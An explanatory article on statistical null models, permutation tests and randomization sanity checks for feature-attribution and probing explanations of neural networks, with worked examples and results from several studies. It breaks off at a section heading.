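# Permutation tests and null-model controls for feature-attribution explanations

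## Attributions, noise and how a permutation test works

A feature attribution method scores how much each input feature or internal component of a machine-learning model contributes to the model's output. Features can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table, and a component can be a single neuron. People use the scores to learn what a prediction depends on, but a high score can be an artifact, meaning a pattern that would appear even if the claimed relation or mechanism were absent. Null models and permutation tests are statistical tools for distinguishing these artifacts from real effects. A null model is a model, dataset or selection that lacks the claimed effect but keeps as much else as possible. A permutation test creates one by shuffling data.

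Attribution methods differ in what they compute. A gradient map takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input. For example, if brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises an image classifier's score for "dog" by 0.03, that pixel gets a value of about 3. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) lists gradient maps among the early methods and credits them to Simonyan and colleagues in 2013.

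A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added. Suppose a model predicts 10 with neither of two features, 14 with income alone, 12 with savings alone and 20 with both. Income adds 4 if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 6. The Shapley value of savings is 4, and the two values sum to the total rise of 10. SHAP is the best-known family of methods based on Shapley values.

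Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across the dataset. If shuffling the "age" column raises the error rate from 10 to 18 percent, the importance of age is 8 percentage points. A permutation test instead uses shuffling to judge whether a result, such as a permutation importance score, is larger than chance would produce.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). Even when two methods agree, both may lack faithfulness, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, not how convincing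 it looks.

### Four kinds of noise

Researchers use the word "noise" for at least four problems, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

Estimation error is the gap between the score a method defines and the number the software returns. Computing an exact Shapley value requires every order in which the features can be added. Ten features have 3,628,800 orders, so common software samples some of them and returns a slightly different answer on each run. More samples shrink the error, but readers seldom learn how large it is. According to *φ-Table* (2025), SHAP users usually average the absolute scores over many predictions and rank the features by size, with no statistical summary of uncertainty or stability. Absolute values cannot cancel out, so a feature whose scores scatter around zero still gets a positive average and a place in the ranking.

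Some associations in a dataset arise by chance. In a set of 40 reviews, the word "Tuesday" may happen to occur mostly in favorable ones. A model trained on those reviews can come to rely on the word, and an accurate attribution method will then show that it does. Estimating the attribution score more precisely won't reveal that the association is a coincidence. Testing for that requires fresh reviews or a calculation of how often an association that strong occurs by chance.

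Other patterns are repeatable but come from the model's architecture or the input, not from what the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of parts of speech in BERT, a language model. A simple classifier can recover many of them from BERT's internal activations even after random numbers have replaced the trained weights, because much of the information is already in the vectors that represent the words and survives the random layers. Collecting more data only makes such a pattern look more significant. The useful comparison is with an untrained model that has the same architecture and input.

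The last problem is selecting the best result from many tests. An analyst who tests 100 irrelevant features, each at a 5 percent threshold, should expect five to pass, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4 percent. Trying several layers, methods or prompts and then publishing the clearest picture has the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* groups a failure to correct for this with estimation error, but the two are worth separating because an analyst can estimate every score perfectly and still select one that is high by chance.

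### The dead salmon study

The standard warning about running many statistical tests comes from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The analyst then tests every voxel. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, ran this procedure on a dead salmon. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling.

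Bennett and colleagues compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. They used a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel, without correcting for the number of voxels, and counted only clusters of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimeters inside the brain cavity. A threshold of 0.001 produces about eight false positives among 8,064 voxels when there is no effect, and neighboring voxels tend to vary together, so a small cluster is not very surprising. They then repeated the analysis with two corrections. One controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the voxels declared significant, and the other the chance of any false positive at all. No voxel was significant under either correction, even when they relaxed both limits to 0.25.

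Many researchers at the time skipped this step. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found corrections in 74 percent of 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, and in 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Researchers who skipped corrections tended to rely on a strict threshold plus a minimum cluster size. The same article cites simulations in which one such rule (p < 0.005 and ten voxels) found clusters in random noise almost every time. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers in the field think about corrections.

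One objection to this argument, from a 2013 talk abstract in Vanderbilt University's *Department of Biostatistics Seminar/Workshop Series*, is that findings of similar size in a dead minnow would have survived the correction. Presumably this is because a minnow's brain fills fewer voxels, so there are fewer tests to correct for. This is a fair reason not to treat the correction as the whole lesson. The choice of subject is the more transferable part. The salmon was a null model, a case in which the claimed effect could not exist, and the researchers ran the complete analysis on it.

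*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a network. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialized BERT and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment of the sentence. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05 before correction for multiple tests. The paper treats this as the easy case, because the correction would remove them. The hard cases are effects that are clearly stronger than chance but no stronger than those in a randomized network.

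### A permutation test by hand

The statistician Ronald Fisher set out the reasoning behind permutation tests in the 1930s. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) retells his thought experiment. Fisher imagined pooling the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen, then dividing the 200 numbers into two new groups of 100 in every possible way. If the two populations are alike, the real difference in average height should be typical of the differences between these new groups.

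Suppose an attribution method gives one word scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three positive texts, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in three negative texts.

1. State the hypothesis. The claim is that the word scores higher in positive texts. The null hypothesis is that the scores have nothing to do with the labels.
2. Choose a test statistic, the single number to compare between the real case and the null cases. Here it is the mean score in positive texts minus the mean score in negative texts: 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
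3. Reshuffle. Leave the six scores as they are and hand out the three "positive" and three "negative" labels again. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to do so, counting the original.
4. Compute the test statistic for every labeling. The 20 results are the null distribution.
5. Find the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. Here it is the share of the 20 results that are 0.5 or more.

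| Difference in means | Labelings that give it | Share of the 20 at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.17 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.50 |
| below zero | 10 | 1.00 |

Only the true labeling gives a difference of 0.5, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If the scores 0.7 and 0.4 were swapped, the difference would be 0.3 and the p-value 0.10.

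With three texts on each side, no result can give a p-value below 0.05. Scores near 1 in the positive texts and near 0 in the negative ones would almost double the effect size (how far the result lies from the null) but leave the p-value unchanged. A two-sided test, which also counts differences of −0.5, gives 2/20 = 0.10. The same limit applies to Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, in which a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first had to sort eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight. Fisher (1956) noted in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* that with three cups of each kind there would be only 20, and the experiment would be useless to anyone who disregards results that chance produces one time in 20. Adding texts lowers the smallest possible p-value, to 1/70 (about 0.014) with four on each side and 1/924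 (about 0.001) with six.

### Exchangeability

Counting labelings in this way assumes that all 20 were equally likely under the null hypothesis. This holds if the data are exchangeable under that hypothesis, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent draws, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck, where each card changes the odds for the next.

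Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, used automated browsers to test whether Google's advertisements responded to a visitor's behavior. The browsers influenced one another. In one set of ten rounds, browsers that ran alone received 37 different advertisements, while browsers that ran alongside seven others received 25. This dependence rules out tests that need independent observations. A permutation test was still valid, because randomly assigning behaviors to browsers makes the browsers exchangeable if the behavior has no effect.

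Exchangeability fails when something other than the claimed effect separates the groups. In Fisher's example, every milk-first cup also has sugar in it. A taster who noticed only the sweetness would separate the two kinds perfectly, and would name them correctly in 35 cases out of 70 instead of 1 in 70. Similarly, if the positive texts among the six are all short, and the attribution method gives words in short texts higher scores, a small p-value may reflect only the difference in length.

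Changes over time often make observations non-exchangeable. The manual for SnPM, a program for permutation tests on brain images, describes 12 scans that took more than two hours, alternating between finger movement and rest. A relabeling that puts the first six scans in one group and the last six in the other compares a fresh subject with a tired one, so the 12 scans are not exchangeable. SnPM's *PET Single-Subject Example* therefore shuffles labels only within blocks of neighboring scans. This protects against drift but makes the p-value coarser, because blocks of four reduce the number of possible labelings from 924 to 216, and blocks of two reduce it to 64.

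Hemerik and Goeman add that in a test based on random sampling, the set of reorderings must form a group in the algebraic sense. This means that it contains the original order, a reordering that undoes each member, and the result of performing any two members in succession. The set of shuffled results is then the same whichever member one starts from, so under the null hypothesis the observed result is equally likely to hold any rank in it, and it lands in the top 5 percent at most 5 percent of the time. Some published studies used only "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each comparison group to the other. These permutations tend to give far too many false positives because they do not form an algebraic group, even though they look fairer. Tests based on random assignment, like Fisher's tea experiment, do not need to meet this requirement, provided the analyst reshuffles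 in the same way as the experimenter originally assigned.

### P-values from random shuffles

Complete enumeration soon becomes impossible. *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods* gives the count for a series of 80 measurements, about 7.16 × 10^118 orderings, and suggests a random sample of, for example, 10,000. With B random draws from the null model, the p-value is

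p = (1 + number of null draws at least as large as the observed value) / (B + 1)

The p-value adds 1 to both the number of null draws that reach the observed value, b, and the total number of null draws, B. Without this correction it could be zero, which a full enumeration can never give because it always includes the original labeling. Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive the correction in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Under the null hypothesis, the observed value is one more draw from the same distribution as the other B, so it is equally likely to hold any of the B + 1 ranks. The number of null draws that reach it is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, and the probability that b or fewer reach it is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

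Calculating the p-value as the plain share of draws that reach the observed value, without adding one to the numerator and denominator, raises the rate of false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant when at most one draw reaches the observed value. Under the null hypothesis, that happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5 percent of the time. The problem grows with the number of tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, with 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero is below any threshold.

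The formula controls false positives for any number of draws, B. The choice of B affects only the p-value's resolution and the test's power to detect a real effect. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), about 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. The formula also applies to the worked example, where none of the 19 other labelings reaches 0.5, so the p-value is (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 0.05.

When random shuffles can repeat, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large, because some shuffles may reproduce the original labeling. For example, if none of 100 shuffles of two groups of five reaches the observed value, the formula gives 0.0099, while Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact one-sided p-value of 0.0080. The difference shrinks toward zero as the number of possible labelings grows.

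Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the observed value as part of the null distribution. A p-value is by definition a probability under the null hypothesis, and under that hypothesis the observed value belongs there. Some statisticians still object on principle. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) reports Pesarin and Salmaso's argument that, if the effect is real, the observed value does not come from the null distribution and should be left out. In that case, including it makes the p-value a little too large, but more shuffles reduce the excess.

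## Choosing a null model that fits the claim

A small p-value counts only against the null model behind it. Shuffling the labels can show that a result depends on the labels, but it leaves open whether an untrained network would do just as well. The null has to match the claim, and many claims about attributions are too vague to match with anything. Suppose a neural network predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan, and an attribution method gives their ZIP code a high score. "ZIP code matters" can then mean at least four things:

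- The data contain the association. Repayment rates differ between ZIP codes by more than chance would produce. This is a claim about borrowers, and an analyst can test it without the network.
- The model uses the feature. The network's predictions change when an analyst changes the ZIP code and leaves everything else alone.
- Training produced the pattern. The score is higher than the same method gives in an untrained copy of the network.
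- The highlighted set beats a random one. The ten features with the highest scores affect the predictions more than ten features drawn at random.

Any of these can be true while another is false. A network may use a feature whose link with repayment is a coincidence in the training data, or ignore a feature with a real link because income already carries the same information. Even an untrained network uses the ZIP code in the sense that changing nearly any input changes its output.

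*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a network's internal activations, on networks for brain recordings. On one dataset, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.793. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The paper then shuffled the labels within each subject 100 times. The average AUROC fell to 0.502, and no shuffle reached 0.793, so the p-value was 0.0099. The activations therefore carry information about the labels. This doesn't show that the information came from pretraining, and the paper notes that none of its label shuffles compares one model with another.

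### Null models and what they test

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys | Question it answers | Cost of each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Inputs and the share of each label | The link between labels and inputs | Do the data contain the association? | Refitting a probe, or retraining the whole model if the claim is about training |
| Labels shuffled within groups | Also the link between labels and the grouping variable, such as text length | The rest of the link | Is there an association beyond the known confounder? | The same |
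| Permuted feature values | The model and the feature's own distribution | The feature's link to the label and to other features | Does this fixed model rely on the feature? | One round of predictions, some on unrealistic inputs |
| Conditionally resampled feature values (drawn from the feature's distribution given the other features) | Also the feature's link to other features | What the feature adds to the others | Does the model rely on information that only this feature carries? | One round of predictions, plus a model of the feature given the others |
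| Full weight randomization | Architecture and inputs | Everything the network learned | Did training produce the pattern? | One run of the analysis, without training |
| Partial weight randomization | Also the trained weights in the untouched parts | What the randomized layers learned | Do those layers add anything? | The same |
| Rotated representation | Distances and angles between activation vectors | The role of individual neurons | Are single neurons special, or would any direction do? | A matrix multiplication and one run |
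| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture, data and early learning | Later learning | When did the pattern appear? | One run, if the developer saved checkpoints |
| Same architecture, other training data | Architecture and training procedure | What this particular data taught | Did this content produce the pattern? | A training run |
| Matched random set | The size of the set and, where relevant, its position or scale | The method's selection | Does the highlighted set beat a random one? | One run |

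*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several of the network nulls and points out that they are easy to build. Anyone with the code for a network can make a hundred randomized copies of it, whereas a neuroscientist has no way to copy a patient's brain with random connections.

A null must change what the test statistic measures. Rotating a layer's activations, for example, doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate to match. Every null draw would tie with the observed value, and the p-value would be 1 however much the network had learned. The same rotation is a sensible null for the claim that a particular neuron responds to dates, because that claim depends on the axes.

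Analysts can also randomize part of the explanation method instead of the network. Sparse autoencoders represent a network's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder keeps its random initial values during training. If a version with a random dictionary scores as well on the usual measures, high scores are poor evidence that the learned dictionary found the network's own features.

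One analysis often needs several nulls. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether a probe can recover word categories from the vectors that Pythia-160M, a small language model, uses to score possible next words. It runs the test at 32 points in the model's training, each time with three controls: a probe fitted to superficial facts about the words, such as length and capitalization; random word sets with similar properties; and labels shuffled among similar words. Because it uses only 20 draws per category, the paper treats the random sets and shuffles as a check for confounders.

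Random weights and shuffled labels also differ in what their p-values mean. In a label shuffle, exchangeability follows from the null hypothesis. With random weights, the null hypothesis is that the trained network is one more draw from the random initializer, which is already known to be false. The p-value then measures how unusual the observed result would be among random networks. Training changes many things, including the size of the weights, and any of them could make the result unusual. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps their sizes, so it is a closer null in this respect.

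*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of how well small language models predict human brain responses, calls its random-weight models a "matched reference", not a permutation null. It mainly compares models trained on children's stories with models trained by the same procedure on computer code. This comparison fits the paper's claim better than the random-weight one because the claim is about the content of the training data.

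### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies weight randomization to three probing tasks. For each task, it trains a probe on every layer of a pretrained language model, trains the same kind of probe on randomized copies of the model, and compares the scores on held-out data. The first version of the paper used 20 randomized copies per task, and the revised version used 100, which allows smaller p-values.

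The sentiment task uses 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was favorable. The probes at every layer did much better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from probes trained on the randomly reinitialized networks, although the gap widened in the later layers.

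In the part-of-speech task, the probe labeled each word in 500 sentences as a noun, a verb and so on. A baseline that always chose the most common label did much worse than the trained network. As in earlier research, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Only those layers scored significantly higher than the randomized networks, and their effect sizes were much smaller than the baseline comparison had suggested.

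The last task comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which argued that language models contain the ingredients of a world model. Probes predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produces in a model, here Pythia-160M. We score them by R-squared, the share of the variation in coordinates that the predictions account for. R-squared is 0 for always predicting the average location and 1 for perfect predictions.

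For this task the researchers randomized only the transformer blocks, which combine information across words, and kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each piece of text at the input. The embeddings alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45. Random blocks reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while trained blocks raised it slightly. (The first version of the paper printed 0.12 for the embeddings, which is inconsistent with its statement that random blocks lowered the score to 0.38.) In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomized ones.

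The distance is large in standard deviations because randomized networks differ very little from one another. The improvement in R-squared itself was small. The result supports the claim that Pythia's later layers make location a little easier to read out than the embeddings do. It cannot show that training as a whole was unnecessary for the 0.45, because the embeddings were also trained. Testing that would require randomizing them too, as in the sentiment task.

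The sentiment result also does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similar result for a network that builds molecules step by step. Probes on an untrained copy recovered every chemical property to within 0.036 of the trained network's score. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained. Yet the trained network can design molecules that chemists could make and that score well, while the untrained one cannot. The paper concludes that its probes are insensitive to what training accomplished and are therefore no evidence of learned chemistry. The same reading fits BERT, since averaging over a sentence and fitting a linear probe may miss what the trained layers do.

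### Why guessing is the wrong comparison

A random network still passes on information about its input, as with parts of speech in BERT. Even if the word vectors are random too, their average over a sentence depends on which words the sentence contains, so a linear probe can learn from labeled examples that sentences with "awful" tend to be negative. The probe learns about sentiment from the labels, and the network only provides a way to tell words apart.

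Guessing, by contrast, doesn't use the sentence at all, so beating that baseline shows only that the activations contain some information about the words, which is true of almost any network. Part-of-speech labels are even easier to recover from this information because many English words nearly always have the same label.

Some controls only compare a probe with chance, even though they look more demanding. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares probes on BERT's vectors with probes on random vectors that match them in size and distribution but contain no linguistic information. A probe can memorize these random vectors, but it can only guess the labels of new text. A random network that takes the actual sentences as input is a stronger null, because its activations still depend on the words.

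### Control tasks

In earlier language research, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network and changed the labels to account for what a probe learns by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be an adverb and "ran" always a pronoun. A probe can learn this control task only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

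On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe labeled 97.2 percent of words correctly on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorizing.

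Selectivity also changed the comparison with another null, an untrained network. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6 percent accuracy, barely more than the 96.3 percent for an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe there must rely more on information the layer has computed.

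In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task gives each word a single tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve a control task is therefore to memorize each word's tag, which makes the task a poor imitation of language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity ranked methods misleadingly. Its method, which prompts the language model to do the labeling, scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the model's own representations may help.

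Researchers still use the idea, adapting the randomness to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will restore a correct answer when researchers insert them elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone cannot explain their success.

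### Errors that full randomization leaves

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that when the null includes full weight reinitialization, "no dead salmon artifacts can remain." This is too strong, because the paper's own formula guarantees only that a random network passes the test at most 5 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.05. Any random network that does pass still yields an apparently significant explanation of a mechanism that does not exist.

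Testing many layers raises the chance of at least one false positive, just as testing many features does. Because the layers of one network resemble one another, this chance is lower than it would be for independent tests, but it can still be well above 5 percent. Comparison with randomized networks rules out artifacts that such networks produce routinely, but some false positives will still occur by chance. Reducing these requires a stricter threshold or a correction for the number of tests.

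The more serious limit is that a fully random network lacks everything that training provides, so beating it shows that some part of training mattered, not that the network learned the concept in the claim. The paper acknowledges this limit when it calls removing these artifacts a "low bar." The comparison also cannot show which of several explanations is right, for instance when a network contains two pathways and either is enough to produce the behavior.

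### Weak and strong nulls

A null is stronger when it preserves more of the ordinary explanations for a result and removes little besides the claimed effect. Gurnee and Tegmark's place coordinates show how much a stronger null can change a conclusion. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) compared language models with static word embeddings, which are fixed vectors computed from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text. These embeddings have no layers and don't vary with context, but they reflect the fact that the names of nearby places tend to appear with similar words.

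| Basis for predicting a place's coordinates | R-squared, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Pythia-2.8B, before any processing | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Average coordinates of the correct country | 0.96 / 0.97 |

All of these results look like evidence of a map when compared with a null of zero. The language models also clearly outperform the word vectors, but mostly by putting places in the right country. Knowing only the country would give an R-squared of 0.96 or more. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), though more strongly than the word vectors' predictions (0.06 and 0.05).

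Barenholtz then tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places that share a name. These reached 0.79 on both coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B. The comparison favors the static vectors because each one is already tied to a specific place, while a language model has to infer the place from its name. Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding cannot establish that language models have a world model, not that they lack one.

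The same paper reexamined a reported "pain axis," a direction in the activations of 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from similar sentences. An earlier review had concluded that vocabulary did not explain the separation, because surface features such as keywords reached an AUROC of only 0.73. That was a weak test of the vocabulary explanation, since averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models.

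Rerunning the whole procedure can also make a null stronger. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies directions in activation space that supposedly encode which answer option a cue pointed to. One of its nulls is a random direction with realistic statistical properties, which tests whether any typical direction affects the output. Another repeats the entire fitting procedure on shuffled labels, which also accounts for effects that fitting creates without real cue information. The paper found the refitted null more discriminating.

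Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, used an AI agent to propose and run tests of 141 hypotheses about how two networks trained on gene activity arrange genes internally. About 27 passed the main null model chosen for them. Fewer than 15 met the strictest standard, which required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every type of null.

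One hypothesis was that the genes form loops in the network's internal space. Compared with shuffled features, the loops were significant in at least 11 of 12 layers in every tissue. A stronger null kept each gene's number of neighbors but changed which genes they were, and none of the 24 tests against it was significant. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbors. The result seems to suggest the opposite, because if graphs with random neighbors have about as many loops, the number of neighbors may be enough to explain them.

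A null can also preserve too much. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to lie close together in these networks, so one of the nulls shuffles labels only among pairs of genes with similar joint activity. Under this null, one distance measure's advantage in finding pairs where one gene regulates the other fell from 0.017 to 0.008 in AUROC and lost significance in two of three tissue datasets. But regulation is one reason genes are active together, so this null keeps part of the effect it is supposed to remove. It is the right null for testing whether the network contains information about regulation beyond what joint activity reveals, but it is too strict for testing whether the network's internal distances reflect regulation at all.

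## Comparing explanations of trained and randomized models

Weight randomization can test both probes and attribution methods. If an attribution method gives nearly the same result for a trained network and for a copy with random weights, the result depends very little on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests of saliency maps, which give every pixel of an image an attribution score. One test randomizes the network's weights, and the other randomizes the labels in its training data.

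### Randomizing the weights

The model parameter randomization test has five steps:

1. Compute saliency maps for a set of images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers.
3. Compute the maps again for the same images and classes.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.
5. Randomize the next layer down as well, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no trained weights remain.

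This is the cascading version. In the independent version, the analyst randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the maps depend on that layer.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. The first two are rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels. One uses signed scores and the other uses absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their averages, their spread and how closely they vary together. The fourth measure correlates histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of the edges in each part of a map. All four equal 1 for identical maps. To see what unrelated maps would score, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every average was within 0.002 of zero.

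### Randomizing the labels

For the companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels and trained a new network of the same architecture until it reproduced more than 95 percent of them. The shuffled labels have no real relationship to the images, so the network has to memorize them and does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared this network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

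One example is a network that diagnoses CT scans. If its attribution maps stay the same when it is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the maps don't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses. Training on random diagnoses preserves more of the original model than randomizing the weights does, because the network still adapts to the images.

### The 2018 results

Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The results were the same whether they drew the random weights from a normal or a uniform distribution.

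| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Adds up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | The map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each nonlinear step on the way back | Almost no change |
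| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the value of the pixel | The signs changed, but the visible shape remained |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | The signs changed, but the visible shape remained |

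The shuffled-label test, which used only the two smaller datasets, gave similar results. Maps from the gradient and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, changed substantially. GradCAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for real explanations.

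The researchers also applied Guided Backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. They could see no difference between the method's maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights.

Maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the input keep their shape when the network is randomized, because black pixels get zero attribution whatever the gradients are. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The products are 0, 0, 3 and −2. If the random network's gradients are −1, 2, −2 and 3, its products are 0, 0, −2 and 3. Both maps highlight the last two pixels because the other two are black. The rank correlation of the absolute values is 0.78, but with the signs included it is −1. Over many random networks, the signed correlation would average near zero, and in the Inception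 v3 experiment it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Convolution also produces recognizable shapes. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the active units change, and so does the gradient. A random filter therefore outlines objects, much as an edge detector does without any training.

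The researchers concluded that people should not choose attribution methods by how convincing the maps look. They presented the tests as a way to rule out a method for a particular purpose, such as debugging a model, and not as a final judgment on existing methods. Others still used the results to accept or reject methods, and most later objections are about whether the tests can justify this.

### When the correct map is the same for both networks

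An MNIST image is nearly all black apart from the digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit and a random network can respond to little else. Correct attribution maps for the two networks may therefore look alike, and their similarity is weak evidence about the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suggested it also applies to ImageNet, where most photographs show one centered object that matches the label.

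They describe the problem as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, but it also determines which images the analyst uses for the test. To separate the effect of the model from that of the task, they compare the maps across several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map for a random network, and the last term is the probability that the image came from task t. The original test is the special case with one ordinary task.

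Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which the correct maps should differ between trained and random networks. In one, they pasted together two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first of two groups of objects, so a network had to find the espresso and ignore the baboon. A trained network reached about 77 percent accuracy. Its Guided Backpropagation maps had positive scores only on the espresso, while a random network's maps had them on both halves. In another task, the network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing, and Guided Backpropagation again produced different maps for trained and random networks.

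These examples disprove the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. They do not make the bone X-ray maps more useful, since a doctor still could not use them to tell a trained network from a random one. The comparison also relies on looking at example maps, a kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues warned about. Similarity scores for a large sample of images would make it stronger. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass on their tasks.

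### Structure that survives in the lower layers

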